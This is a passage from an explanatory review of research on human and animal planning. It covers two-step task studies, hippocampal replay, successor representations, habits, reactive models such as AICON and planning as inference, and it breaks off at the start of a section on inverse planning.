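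The most selective result comes from a 2021 experiment in mice by Akam and others, which Miranda and colleagues cite. Inhibiting the anterior cingulate impaired the animals' use of the transitions but not their use of rewards. A general loss of attention or motivation would probably have affected both. The result fits the recordings from monkeys well, although the species differ.

In people, the evidence is less specific. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that dopamine precursors, substances the body turns into dopamine, influence the balance between planning and model-free learning in the two-step task. Even if dopamine carried only model-free errors, a drug could change this balance by strengthening or weakening model-free learning, because the model-based weight is a proportion. Dopamine neurons also project to many parts of the brain and probably do different things in different parts,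 so a change in behaviour after a drug does not show which region was responsible.

Magnetic stimulation is more local. A coil held against the head briefly disturbs the cortex beneath it. Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar (2022), in *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, cite evidence that stimulating the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex can disrupt model-based performance. They also note that this performance depends on attention and may depend on working memory, so stimulation might reduce it by disrupting either one.

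*Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* links damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the inner side of the frontal lobe, to impaired planning in complex tasks. It also uses the two-step task, with separate measures of model-based and model-free learning. People may plan badly because they misjudge outcomes, overlook options or lose their place in a sequence. The two-step task requires little searching for options or keeping track of a sequence, so it could miss a serious impairment. Vikbladh, Meager and colleagues (2019) found in *Hippocampal Contributions to Model-Based Planning and Spatial Memory* that damage to the hippocampus also affects planning, as well as memory for places.

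### From a value to a search

If a brain region carries the planner's value for A, 0.53, the person must have used the fact that A leads to the pink pair 70% of the time, because the value depends on it. But they may have used it at any time before the choice.

Doody and colleagues found evidence that people sometimes use a model when the reward arrives. In their version of the two-step task, the first two options differed in both colour and shape. The colour determined which pair of options was likely to follow, and participants were told the shape did not matter. At the end of each trial, they rated how likely one of the shapes was to be rewarding.

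The 26 people in the analysis rated a shape higher if it had been part of a rewarded choice, although their ratings should not have changed. The increase was larger when the reward had followed a common transition than when it had followed a rare one. Nobody needed to plan with the shapes, so knowledge of the transitions had apparently affected how people assigned credit after the reward. Further checks gave no sign that they were recalculating the ratings each time. The effect was absent in people who had not been told how the task worked.

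A person who learns in this way can store 0.53 and look it up on the next trial. A scan at that point would show a model-based value but no search. Even someone who computes the value at the moment of choice doesn't have to search the tree branch by branch, because in a task this small a network of neurons like the one Daw describes could compute all the values together.

Signals for the separate branches of a tree are closer to what a search would produce. In *Mapping value based planning and extensively trained choice in the human brain*, Wunderlich, Dayan and Dolan (2012) looked for these signals in a task with three consecutive choices, some made by a computer opponent. If the left branch leads to a choice between 8 and 2 points, the right branch leads to a choice between 5 and 4, and the opponent will pick the lower number, then the left branch is worth 2 and the right one 4, so the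 person should go right. Wunderlich and colleagues found activity that followed the values of individual branches. A person relying on one stored value per action would not need those branch values. But Daw's network would also contain a value for each branch, and brain images taken every few seconds are too slow to show whether the brain computed the values one after another.

A value signal also doesn't show that a person looked for the best path. When researchers compute the value of a first step, they usually assume that the person will choose the best option at the next step. Brain activity can correlate with this value even in someone who often chooses a different option, as Daw's participants did. A satisficer who accepts any option worth at least 0.5 also has to work out that A is worth 0.53, but could then take A without considering B.

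## Does the brain simulate future steps when people plan?

Tolman argued that animals use a learned map, which he called a *cognitive map*, partly because rats that had explored a maze freely could later take efficient routes to a goal. A rat with such a map could step through possible routes in its head before it moves, or it could look up values it worked out earlier. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need to know which place the brain represents from moment to moment.

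### Reading a position from neurons

In rats, researchers can find out whether the brain simulates future steps by recording *place cells*. These neurons are in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, and each one fires mostly when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. Once researchers have recorded where each cell fires as the animal moves around, they can work out a position from a pattern of firing.

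Suppose one cell in a rat's hippocampus fires ten times a second on the left arm of a maze and once a second on the right arm, and another cell does the reverse. In a tenth of a second, the first cell fires twice and the second not at all. If the spikes are independent of one another, this pattern is 100 times as probable on the left arm as on the right. Someone who considered both arms equally likely beforehand should now be about 99% sure of the left. If the rat is still on its way to the fork, its hippocampus is representing the left arm before the rat has reached it.

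This calculation always gives a position, even when the firing is random, and a series of random positions can look like a path. Researchers therefore repeat the analysis after shuffling the data, for example by swapping the cells' identities, to see how often a path appears by chance.

### Paths ahead of a rat

In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish decoded position from brain activity in rats that had paused at a choice point. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, the decoded position swept forward along the possible paths. Rats often look back and forth during such pauses, so the sweeps seemed to show what they were considering. But researchers struggled to connect such activity to the route an animal then took, partly because they could not record from enough cells at once.

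Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, recorded from 103 to 250 neurons at a time in four rats. The rats searched for liquid chocolate, which came from one of 36 wells in an open arena two metres square. They alternated between finding chocolate at an unknown well and returning to a home well, which the researchers moved each day. The unknown well was different in each of the first 19 trials of a day, so every trip home in those trials had a new combination of start and goal.

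While the rats stood still, their place cells fired in short bursts, and the position decoded from each burst moved along a path. The researchers found 2,028 of these events, which lasted about 104 milliseconds on average and covered 40 to 199 centimetres. A rat running at 50 centimetres a second would take two seconds to cover a metre, about 20 times as long as the average event. These events are a form of *replay*, although the animal need not have taken the path before.

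When a rat was away from home, these paths ended at the home well more often than anywhere else. They also matched the route the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken, even in the first 19 trials. When the rat went somewhere other than home, the paths tended to match that route instead. Simple repetition of earlier trips can't easily explain these results.

The arena had no internal walls, however, so the rats did not have to find a way around obstacles. Pfeiffer and Foster left open whether such sequences could find the best path in a harder maze. A sequence that matches the rat's coming route may also reflect a decision the rat has already made. Interrupting these bursts in awake rats impaired working memory but not memory for fixed locations, which is some evidence that the bursts affect behaviour.

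### Looking for future states in people

Bradley Doll and colleagues (2015) used functional MRI to look for a similar signal in 20 people. In their version of the two-step task, each trial began with a choice between two faces or two tools. One face and one tool always led to a pair of scenes, and the other face and tool always led to a pair of body parts. Scenes and body parts activate different areas of the visual system, so the researchers could test whether someone choosing between faces already showed activity typical of scenes.

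The blood signal is slow, so seeing the second pair could have contaminated the measurement. To avoid this, the researchers replaced the second pair with grey boxes on 68 of the 272 trials and analysed only those trials. People whose choices were more model-based showed more activity for the category they had chosen to visit than for the other one, though the relationship was only just statistically significant (p = 0.036). On trials where this activity was stronger, part of the prefrontal cortex also carried a stronger model-based value signal.

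This result links thinking of the next state to model-based choice, which earlier studies of value had not done. But the measure was activity for the chosen category minus activity for the other, so someone who imagined both outcomes equally would score zero, and someone who chose by habit and then pictured what was coming would score highly. The brain scans are also too slow to show whether the choice or the mental picture came first.

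Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the weak magnetic fields produced by neurons' electrical activity, with millisecond precision. Researchers train a program to recognise the activity that each of several pictures evokes, then look for the same patterns while no picture is on the screen. If the pattern for one picture tends to follow the pattern for its neighbour in a sequence after a fixed delay, they infer that the brain is running through that sequence.

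In *Fast Sequences of Non-spatial State Representations in Humans*, people chose paths through a set of six pictures. Their brain activity represented about four pictures in sequence, 40 milliseconds apart. Each sequence lasted 120 milliseconds, similar to the events in rats. However, the sequences ran backwards along the paths, and they contained the path the person then chose no more often than chance. Both findings count against the simplest explanation, that people were previewing their next moves.

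Later studies found delays of 40 to 200 milliseconds between steps. A slower process also seems to exist, taking about 800 milliseconds per state, and Kuperwajs and colleagues think it is closer to the conscious experience of planning. *Consolidation of Sequential Planning* used choices and reaction times to separate people's step-by-step planning from other strategies, and found markers of step-by-step simulation in the anterior medial temporal lobe, a region that includes part of the hippocampus. When participants returned a week later, they planned more, and the markers in the prefrontal cortex were stronger.

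A person could go through 75 states a minute at 800 milliseconds each, or 1,500 at 40 milliseconds each. Simon and Newell estimated about ten a minute from people thinking aloud. The figures are not directly comparable, because a state of knowledge in a puzzle takes more work to reach than the next picture in a learned sequence. But the slow process is close enough to the older estimate that it could plausibly be part of deliberate search. Nobody yet knows whether the fast and slow processes have different functions.

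### What hippocampal damage changes

If planning depends on the hippocampus, people with a damaged hippocampus should plan less. Vikbladh and colleagues compared 19 patients who had had the front of one temporal lobe removed to treat epilepsy with 19 healthy people of similar age and IQ on 200 trials of the two-step task. The surgery had removed an average of 54% of the hippocampus in patients operated on on the left side and 63% in those operated on on the right.

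The healthy group showed the usual mixture of planning and model-free learning, while the patients relied relatively less on planning (p = 0.043). In the fitted model, rewards also had a stronger model-free effect on the patients' choices, which a general loss of attention would not explain. The shift was related to how much of the right hippocampus was missing, even after the researchers controlled for total tissue removed. But patients with surgery on the right had also lost much more tissue overall, and the two effects are hard to separate in so few people.

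The same participants also had to remember where objects belonged in a virtual arena. The patients were worse at using the arena's boundary to recall these locations. Among the healthy participants, those who used the boundary better also planned more, and this link was weaker in the patients. Planning and memory for places therefore seem to depend on some of the same mechanisms.

Evidence from rats is less consistent. Hippocampal damage has had negligible effects in the lever-pressing tests for habit. A 2017 experiment found that it impaired planning in a task with several steps, but those rats had trained so long that they could have learned habits that look like plans.

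*A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* (Geerts, Chersi and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the hippocampus mainly supplies knowledge of how states are related. The model's hippocampus stores a successor representation, so it can combine predictions of future states with current rewards without stepping through a path. Together with a model-free system, it reproduced people's choices in multistep tasks and the effects of hippocampal damage on rats' navigation. The patients' results are therefore good evidence that the hippocampus contributes to model-based choice, but not that it does so by simulating future steps.

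### Which step is worth replaying?

Replay often runs backwards or occurs when there is nothing to decide, which may seem odd if it is for planning. In 2018, Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed an explanation in which each replayed step updates a stored value, and the best step to replay is the one whose update would most improve later choices.

The update resembles a standard rule of model-free learning, which Jensen (2023) sets out in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*. The stored value of action a in state s moves towards

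r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

where the last term is the discounted value of the best action in the next state, s′. In ordinary model-free learning, the step has just happened. In replay, it comes from memory or from a model.

Mattar and Daw calculate the priority of a step by multiplying two factors:

- *Gain* is how much more reward a person would expect from one visit to the state by choosing with the updated values instead of the old ones.
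- *Need* is how often the person expects to be in that state in future, with later visits counting for less.

Suppose the bridge from the earlier example will be closed for a week. The commuter has already worked out that the office is now 40 minutes from the barrier via the ring road. Replaying the ten-minute drive to the bridge changes the stored value of the bridge road from −20 to −10 + (−40) = −50. The ring road, at −30, is now the better choice, so the gain is 20 minutes per trip. The table compares this step with two others, ignoring discounting.

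| Step replayed | Effect on the choice | Gain | Need | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge road from home | Switches to the ring road | 20 | 5 trips | 100 |
| Bridge road from a friend's house | Switches to another route | 30 | 1 trip | 30 |
| Ring road from home, now 33 minutes instead of 30 | None | 0 | 5 trips | 0 |

The commuter should therefore replay the drive from home first. Slower traffic on the ring road changes a stored value but not what the commuter does, so it isn't worth replaying.

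The theory also explains the direction of replay. The value of the bridge road could change only after the value at the barrier had changed. In general, new information about an outcome makes it worth updating the step before it, then the step before that, which produces a backward sequence. When someone is about to set out, need is greatest for the places just ahead, which favours a forward sequence.

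Simulations based on these two factors reproduce many of the replay patterns researchers have seen in rats. But the theory describes which replays would be most useful, not how the brain finds them. Calculating the exact gain of an update requires working out its result first, which leaves little computation to save. The brain would have to use some sign that is easier to compute, such as surprise, to judge whether a step is worth replaying.

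Planning in this sense can happen long before a choice, so a replayed sequence that doesn't match the next choice isn't evidence against it. This makes the theory harder to test by comparing replays with choices.

### Planning or keeping memories?

The main alternative is that replay maintains memories, particularly those that an animal or person might otherwise lose. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found evidence for both functions in people. Before a choice, fast replay of possible future paths was stronger when planning was more beneficial. After people saw the result, replay favoured paths they had visited less in the recent past.

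A planner needs the replay that occurs before the choice. The replay afterwards is harder to explain by gain and need, because people had no immediate use for the neglected paths and had learned nothing new about them. It makes more sense if memories of those paths were the most likely to fade.

People also replay sequences when they have no plan to make. Wittkuhn (2024) showed people pictures in a partly predictable order and reports backward replay in visual areas during ten-second pauses in the task. About half of the participants showed no conscious knowledge that there was an order, so it is very unlikely that they were deliberately searching it for a route.

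*Sequential replay of non-spatial task states in the human hippocampus* (2019) reports that the hippocampus also produces sequences at rest, replaying patterns from a decision task in the order people had experienced them. This replay could strengthen memory of the task, prepare later decisions, or both.

*Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* gives better evidence that brain activity at rest can help with later decisions. People first learned where each choice led, and later learned that the rewards at the second stage had changed. To choose well at the first stage, they had to combine what they knew about where each choice led with the new rewards. People whose brains showed stronger signs of first-stage activity during rest were more likely to change their choices appropriately. The study used functional MRI, which was too slow to show whether the brain had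 replayed the steps in order.

When people replay may also depend on how they make decisions. In *The roles of online and offline replay in planning*, people moved between pictures worth different numbers of points, sometimes making one move and sometimes two. The best single move could be a poor first move of two, so playing well meant adapting to the number of moves. People who adapted more flexibly replayed more during the task, while less flexible people replayed more of their previously preferred paths during rest. This difference would not be expected if replay only maintained memories, but it is a correlation across people, so it does not show that replay made anyone more flexible.

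The evidence therefore supports neither a purely planning account nor a purely memory account of replay. To conclude that replay reflects planning, researchers have to show that its content or timing follows the demands of a decision, as Wimmer and colleagues did for the period before a choice.

### The prefrontal cortex

In a recent study, *Human hippocampal ripples coordinate planning sequences and compositional representations in neocortex*, He, Wang and colleagues recorded from electrodes inside the brains of 28 patients with epilepsy as they worked out how to combine familiar elements in two tasks that resembled building with Lego. During short bursts of fast hippocampal activity, called ripples, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex moved towards the solution. Patients with stronger coordination between the two regions solved the problems more efficiently. Ripples also accompany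 replay in rats, so the finding connects the animal recordings to human problem solving more directly than MEG can.

Huang, Bisby and colleagues (2026), in *Human hippocampal theta–gamma coupling coordinates sequential planning during navigation*, used MEG to study how the brain might keep several steps in order. Their results are consistent with the brain representing successive locations in bursts of fast activity, each at a later point in a slower wave called theta. This arrangement could hold a planned route, but it does not explain how the person chose that route, and researchers had already proposed the same arrangement for short-term memory.

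Theorists have recently proposed that the prefrontal cortex represents a whole future path at once, with separate activity for each step ahead, instead of going through the steps one by one. The connections between neurons would reflect which states can follow which, and the activity would settle into a path that is both possible and rewarding. Such a network would use a model to plan, but it would not produce a step-by-step sequence of activity that researchers could record. The proposal would also fit the effects of prefrontal damage, which spares well-practised responses but causes problems when people have to pursue different goals at different times.

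### One path at a time, or a tree?

If the brain searches a decision tree, its activity should represent different branches in sequence. With two forks in a row, it might represent the left branch, then each of its two continuations, and then the right branch and its continuations. The single paths that Pfeiffer and Foster decoded do not show this pattern.

The closest evidence comes from Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*. Their rats ran towards a fork and had to choose the left or right arm from memory. Hippocampal activity follows the theta wave, which in these rats repeated about eight times a second. In some periods, the position decoded from this activity switched between the arms on every cycle, so each arm was represented for about an eighth of a second at a time. This happened even when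 the rats ran fast without stopping to look around.

If each cycle represented an arm at random, four cycles in a row would alternate one time in eight. To test whether chance could explain the alternation, the researchers shuffled the order of the cycles 10,000 times. Regular alternation was rarely as common in the shuffled data as in the real data (p = 0.0034). Of the 141 periods of regular alternation they found, 93 were also unlikely to be chance when tested individually.

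Within a cycle, hippocampal activity tended to represent the rat's present position first and a possible future position later. The represented position moved from the rat's present position to one arm, back, and then out to the other arm. This sequence resembles in form the progressive deepening of de Groot's chess players. But the maze had only one fork, and the arm represented did not reliably predict the rat's choice. Kay and colleagues also did not show that the rats compared the arms' values.

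Another part of the brain could make that comparison. *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* reports that fast sequences in the rat hippocampus represented both alternatives, while those in the prefrontal cortex predicted the coming choice. One would expect this if the hippocampus supplied options and the prefrontal cortex selected one, but the prefrontal activity might equally reflect a choice made elsewhere.

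*Generative replay underlies compositional inference in the hippocampal-prefrontal circuit* reports the human evidence closest to search in Newell and Simon's sense. Twenty people trained for two days to work out how building blocks fitted together to form a shape. During MEG recording, fast sequences of neural activity linked blocks in possible arrangements and gradually converged on the correct one. This looks like mentally trying out hypotheses, but the participants were working out how an existing shape was put together, not which actions to take, and the sequences were not whole branching plans.

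A planner may not need a tree of possible paths. Researchers have trained an artificial network to find its way through mazes by either moving or simulating one possible path at a time, without having to hold several at once. Simulating a path took 120 milliseconds and moving took 400, so the network could test a path and change its choice before moving.

No recording has yet shown a person's brain searching a branching tree. MEG studies usually average the order of states over many trials, so a person who simulates one path per trial, but not always the same one, could produce much the same result as a person who explores several branches on every trial. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need a task with at least two successive forks and a signal clear enough to follow a single decision from beginning to end.

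## Can people pursue goals without searching?

People often adapt sensibly when circumstances change, which is the main reason for thinking they search a model. But they could do much of this adapting with less work by using stored predictions, repeating earlier actions or reacting to their immediate surroundings.

### Storing where each state leads

A successor representation stores how often a person can expect to visit each state in future, given the present state and a policy. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, define it in a way that comes to

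M(s, x) = E[ 1(s₁ = x) + γ · 1(s₂ = x) + γ² · 1(s₃ = x) + … ]

Here s is the present state, s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the states that follow it, and E means the average over everything that could happen under the policy. The term 1(s₁ = x) equals 1 if the next state is x and 0 otherwise. As usual, γ is the discount rate. The value of a state is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, x) · R(x)

where R(x) is the reward for being in x, and Σ means summing over all the states.

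Suppose a commuter drives from home to a bridge and from the bridge to the office, with γ = 0.9. The commuter stores these predictions:

| Starting from | Visits to the bridge | Visits to the office |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 1 | 0.9 |
| Bridge | 0 | 1 |

If the office is worth 10 and the bridge 0, home is worth 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the office becomes worth 20, the commuter can change that one number and get 18 for home without having to imagine the drive.

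Now suppose a friend drops the commuter at the bridge, and the commuter finds it closed. The prediction for the bridge and the office falls from 1 to 0. But the prediction for home and the office is stored separately and stays at 0.9, so home still seems worth 9. If the commuter corrects predictions by a fifth of the error, one wasted trip from home lowers that prediction to 0.72 and home's value to 7.2. A planner who stores single steps and works out the rest would not have made the trip.

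The correction works like model-free learning, except that the commuter learns to predict visits instead of rewards. In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) use this similarity to explain how a simple learning process in the brain could produce behaviour that looks model-based.

### New rewards and new routes

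Most earlier experiments changed only the rewards, so they could not distinguish planning from a successor representation. In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues changed either the rewards or the routes. Participants first saw two sequences of pictures:

- 1 → 3 → 5, which ended with $10
- 2 → 4 → 6, which ended with $1

Participants then saw only the later parts of the sequences. In one condition the rewards had swapped, so 5 now brought $1 and 6 brought $10. In the other, the routes had swapped, so 3 led to 6 and 4 led to 5. Finally, they said whether they preferred to start from 1 or 2. The better choice was now 2 in both conditions.

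A planner would answer correctly whether the rewards or the routes had changed. A model-free learner would fail in both conditions, because participants had not seen states 1 or 2 since the change. Someone with only a successor representation would succeed after the rewards changed but fail after the routes changed. Participants adapted in both conditions, but did better when the rewards had changed. They also took longer to answer after the routes changed, perhaps because they had to work out the new sequence.

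Momennejad and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether people simply learn new routes more slowly than new rewards. This time, participants made choices along the way. In one condition, a large new reward appeared at an end state that people had previously had no reason to visit. Only a reward had changed, but a person relying on a successor representation would miss it, because the representation predicts where they will go under the old policy. People did about as badly here as when the routes changed, so slow learning of routes cannot explain the difference. They concluded that people combine a successor representation with planning.

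The result has at least one other explanation. Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen (2024), in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, simulated the first experiment with a neural network that recalls individual past experiences and uses the current context to select among them. They report that the network accounts for people's behaviour. The experiment is therefore good evidence against pure planning, but weaker evidence that people store this particular kind of prediction.

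Kahn and Daw (2025), in *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, looked for the same mixture in repeated choices. Their 100 participants sailed to one of two islands and then chose between two boats there, each with its own chance of holding treasure. Suppose the chances are 15% and 85% at one island and 32.5% and 67.5% at the other, and people have learned to pick the second boat at each. If the islands swap these pairs of chances, the second boat is still better at both, so people's old predictions about which boat they will pick remain useful.

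If the boats at each island swap instead, someone who still expects to pick the second boat will value the islands at 15% and 32.5% and sail to the wrong one. A planner expects to pick the better boat and so compares 85% with 67.5%. People's choices reflected a mix of both methods, which varied from person to person. People relied less on the successor representation after changes that made its predictions unreliable. A resource-rational person would do the same, although the study does not show how people judge when the predictions are unreliable.

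### Repeating an action because it is familiar

Both methods above use rewards. In *Habits without values* (2019), Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed that habits do not. In their theory, a person's tendency to take an action in a given situation grows each time they take it, whatever the result:

new strength = old strength + α · (1 − old strength)

The strength of every action the person did not take shrinks towards 0 at the same rate, α. If α is 0.2 and the strength of taking the bridge road starts at 0, it reaches 0.2 after one morning of driving that way, 0.36 after two and 0.89 after ten. It would grow just as fast if every drive ended in a traffic jam.

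Habit formed by repetition explains why someone might set off towards the office on a day off, and why a well-trained rat may keep pressing a lever for food when it is not hungry. A model-free learner would do the same, but the two accounts differ when someone has often repeated a poor choice. Suppose roadworks force a commuter onto a slow road for a month. When the fast road reopens, a model-free learner will prefer it because its stored value is higher, whereas the habit formed during the roadworks will favour the slow road.

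Repetition cannot explain how the commuter first came to choose a good road, or why people in the two-step task repeat a choice more often after a coin than after a zero, since the habit strengthens equally after either outcome. Miller and colleagues therefore add a goal-directed system whose choices the habit gradually copies, and that system could still search. Morris and Cushman leave open whether model-free learning is the right description of habits, so evidence for either is not automatically evidence for the other.

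### Treating several actions as one

People also run through familiar sequences without deciding on each step, as when they tie their shoelaces. Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine proposed that such sequences produce the apparently model-free choices in the two-step task. Their explanation requires that someone who wins a coin after a rare transition notices only how the sequence ended, and so repeats all of it, including the first choice.

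Morris and Cushman saw that this works only if every win looks the same. In their first experiment, with 96 people, the outcome was between −5 and 5 points, and the final screen showed which option had produced it. A planner would now connect the points with that option and choose the first action most likely to lead to it. People still tended to repeat the first choice after a good result, even when a rare transition had led to it.

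The participants also used sequences. After a good result, those who repeated their first choice tended to repeat the second as well, even if the first had led them to the other pair, and they did so faster. The model comparison was less clear, since the second-best model had no sequences and fit only somewhat worse than the best.

In the second experiment, either first choice led to the same extra state 20% of the time. A reward there is no evidence of which first choice is better, so a planner should ignore it. The 197 people in the analysis were nevertheless more likely to repeat their first choice after a reward in that state. But these rewards had no detectable effect on whether they repeated a whole sequence, as one would expect if they selected sequences by planning.

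Learned sequences can explain fast, fluent behaviour, but not how people change what they are doing partway through when something unexpected happens. These sequences reduce the number of decisions a planner has to make, so they make search easier without necessarily replacing it.

### Planning that becomes automatic

If model-based choice always required deliberate search, a second demanding task should interfere with it. Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015) tested this over three days in *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*. In some blocks of the two-step task, two numbers of different sizes appeared above the options. After the trial, participants had to recall which side had shown the physically larger number or the one with the higher value.

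One group of 22 people did the second task alongside the two-step task every day. On the first day, the second task lowered their model-based weight by 0.12. Another group of 23 practised the two-step task alone for two days and had the second task added only on the third. The second task then had no detectable effect on their model-based weight, although it made their choices more erratic. Finding no effect in 23 people is not strong evidence by itself. The change within the first group is more convincing, because their weight under the second task rose by 0.32 between the first day and the third.

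Economides and colleagues offer several explanations. People may calculate more efficiently after practice, or find it easier to recognise the pictures and remember recent outcomes. They may also update their stored values at the end of each trial and look them up on the next. Alternatively, they may be using Akam and colleagues' sophisticated habits, which need no model. The experiment shows that model-based choices need not take much effort in a small, familiar task, but it gives no reason to expect the same in a new maze or puzzle.

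### Reacting without looking ahead

Stored predictions and habits depend on past experience with the task. A robotics model called AICON can solve new problems without either, and without looking ahead. *No Plan, Yet Human* (Migacev, Mengers and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the Tower of London, a clinical test of planning. The test resembles the Tower of Hanoi, but people rearrange three coloured beads on pegs of different heights to match a pattern.

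The researchers gave AICON the rules in the form of a network that tracks where the beads are, which ones can move and which positions are free. At each step, AICON:

1. Measures the mismatch between the present arrangement and the goal.
2. Calculates how strongly each possible move would reduce that mismatch, either directly or by clearing the way for another move.
3. Makes the move with the strongest effect, then starts again from the new arrangement.

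Suppose the red bead can go straight to its place, but the yellow one has a blue bead on top. The calculation links moving the blue bead to freeing the yellow one, and freeing the yellow one to the goal. The effect weakens as these chains get longer. If every link halved it, a move that needs two preparatory moves would have a quarter of the effect of a direct one. AICON therefore has trouble when it must make several moves before it makes visible progress.

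Migacev and colleagues compared AICON with results from 155 healthy people, 51 with Parkinson's disease, 29 with mild cognitive impairment and 60 who had had a stroke. They ranked 24 problems by how many people solved them and, separately, by how many extra moves people made. They measured fit with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of problems that a model orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. The 24 problems make 276 pairs, so a model that ordered 207 correctly and 69 incorrectly would score 0.5.

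The comparison included two planning models based on breadth-first search, which examines all positions one move away, then all those two moves away, and so on. One model searched in a single direction, and the other searched from the start and the goal at once. Another comparison used the smallest number of moves needed to solve each problem. The researchers adjusted AICON's two parameters on 22 problems and tested it on the remaining two, repeating this for 120 different pairs.

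AICON's τ on the held-out problems was positive in all four groups. For healthy people, search did as well as AICON or better. AICON did better for each group of patients, but its lead over all the alternatives was statistically significant only for Parkinson's disease and stroke. The observation that AICON fails in ways that resemble Parkinson's disease had already appeared in an earlier paper on AICON, so this explanation predates the results.

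However, AICON was compared with weak planning models. Migacev and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which breadth-first search matched healthy people's behaviour poorly, while planners that adjust how far they look ahead matched it best. They did not test such a planner on the patients, and one that looked only a move or two ahead might fail in much the same way as AICON. Much of the fit also came from distinguishing easy from hard problems, which every model could do. When both held-out problems were easy or both were hard, no individual comparison was significant.

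The study therefore suggests that people react more and plan less when their ability to plan is reduced. It is not evidence that they have no model, because AICON's network contains the rules of the task. AICON's chains of obstacles also resemble the subgoals of means-ends analysis. The main difference from Newell and Simon's solver is that AICON never generates and examines possible future states.

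### Planning as inference

Another approach treats planning as a problem in probability. The planner assumes that the goal has been reached and infers which action probably led to it, instead of working out which action has the best consequences.

Suppose the commuter wants to arrive by nine. The bridge road achieves this on 90% of mornings and the ring road on 60%. If the commuter starts with no preference between them, Bayes' rule gives

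P(bridge | on time) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

The bridge road comes out ahead, as it would for a planner who compares 90% with 60%. Inference still requires those two percentages, which the commuter could get by imagining each drive step by step, looking up stored predictions or updating many probabilities together. In this simple form, planning as inference describes the same choice in other terms and leaves open whether the person searches.

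Planning as inference can make different predictions from choosing the action most likely to succeed if the theory adds something to the calculation, such as habit. For example, a commuter might take the ring road 80% of the time and another route 20% of the time, with a 60% chance of arriving on time by the ring road and 90% by the other route. If the calculation starts from that habit, the probability of the ring road given an on-time arrival is (0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.73. The theory then favours the ring road, even though the other route is more likely to get the commuter there on time.

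*Active inference*, a prominent theory of this kind, adds curiosity by scoring an action on how well its expected result matches the person's preferences plus how much they expect to learn from it. *Active inference and the two-step task* (Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg, 2022) compared this theory with the usual mixture of planning and model-free learning on four datasets from 278 people. Active inference described two of the datasets better, and the two models did about equally well on the others. About half of the participants seemed to value information, although the active inference model did not fully capture how they explored.

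These results do not favour inference over search. Gijsen and colleagues' model uses the same transition probabilities as an ordinary planner, and part of its advantage seems to come from tracking uncertainty about each option. They also point out that without the reward for information, active inference can behave almost exactly like a learner that maximises reward, especially in simple tasks. Active inference is also compatible with stored predictions, and *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) combines the two.

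### Do people maximise a reward?

All these accounts take the person's goal as given, and most express it as a reward. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, object that people and animals set their own goals, and that outside the laboratory there is usually no true reward function to discover. People also play, create things and follow their curiosity, which is hard to describe as collecting a reward from the environment.

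The standard reply is the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that any goal can be written as the maximisation of a suitable total reward. Someone who wants to walk to the park might receive a reward of 1 for getting there. If they also want coffee on the way, they receive the reward only when they arrive with coffee, and the description of each state has to include whether they have bought it. The mathematics is the same whether the reward comes from an experimenter or from the person's own wishes.

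This works for many goals, but Amir and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that some cannot be fully expressed in this way. Suppose a guard tries to be unpredictable by choosing between two routes at random, taking each half the time. If the routes bring rewards r₁ and r₂, and the guard takes the first with probability p, the average reward is p · r₁ + (1 − p) · r₂. This is highest at p = 1 if r₁ is larger and at p = 0 if r₂ is larger. If the rewards are equal, every value of p is equally good, so no choice of rewards makes p = ½ better than every other value. Amir and colleagues propose instead to define a goal as a preference among whole patterns of experience, which could include a preference for an even mixture.

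The objection counts against reward maximisation as a complete theory of goals, but not against search. Newell and Simon's solver searches for a goal state and needs no reward function. If anything, people need some kind of model more when a goal is new, because they don't yet have a habit or stored value for it.

Even then, people may not search for a new solution. Carvalho and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Momchil Tomov and others, in which people practised two-step tasks whose outcomes had several features. The researchers varied the value of each feature between tasks, much as food matters more to a hungry person and coffee to a sleepy one. In a final trial with a new combination of values, people tended to reuse whichever of their earlier solutions worked better for the new goal, even when a solution they had not practised would have been better.

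## What goes wrong when planning is assumed in order to infer people's goals?

An observer who knows a person's goal can use a theory of planning to predict what the person will do. In *inverse planning*, the observer instead sees what the person does, assumes that the person plans well in a Markov decision process, and infers which goal would have led to those actions. *Inverse reinforcement learning* uses the same reasoning to infer a whole reward function. If people don't plan as the observer assumes, the observer can get their goals wrong.

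Economists independently developed a similar method, and Rawat and Rust (2026) explain why in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the rate has varied too little for a summary of past choices to show what a lower tax would do. Researchers therefore estimated car owners' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then calculated what the same people would do under other taxes.

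### The noisy-choice formula

People don't always choose the same option in the same situation, so the observer has to allow for some inconsistency. The usual assumption extends the choice formula from the two-step task to any number of actions:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a))

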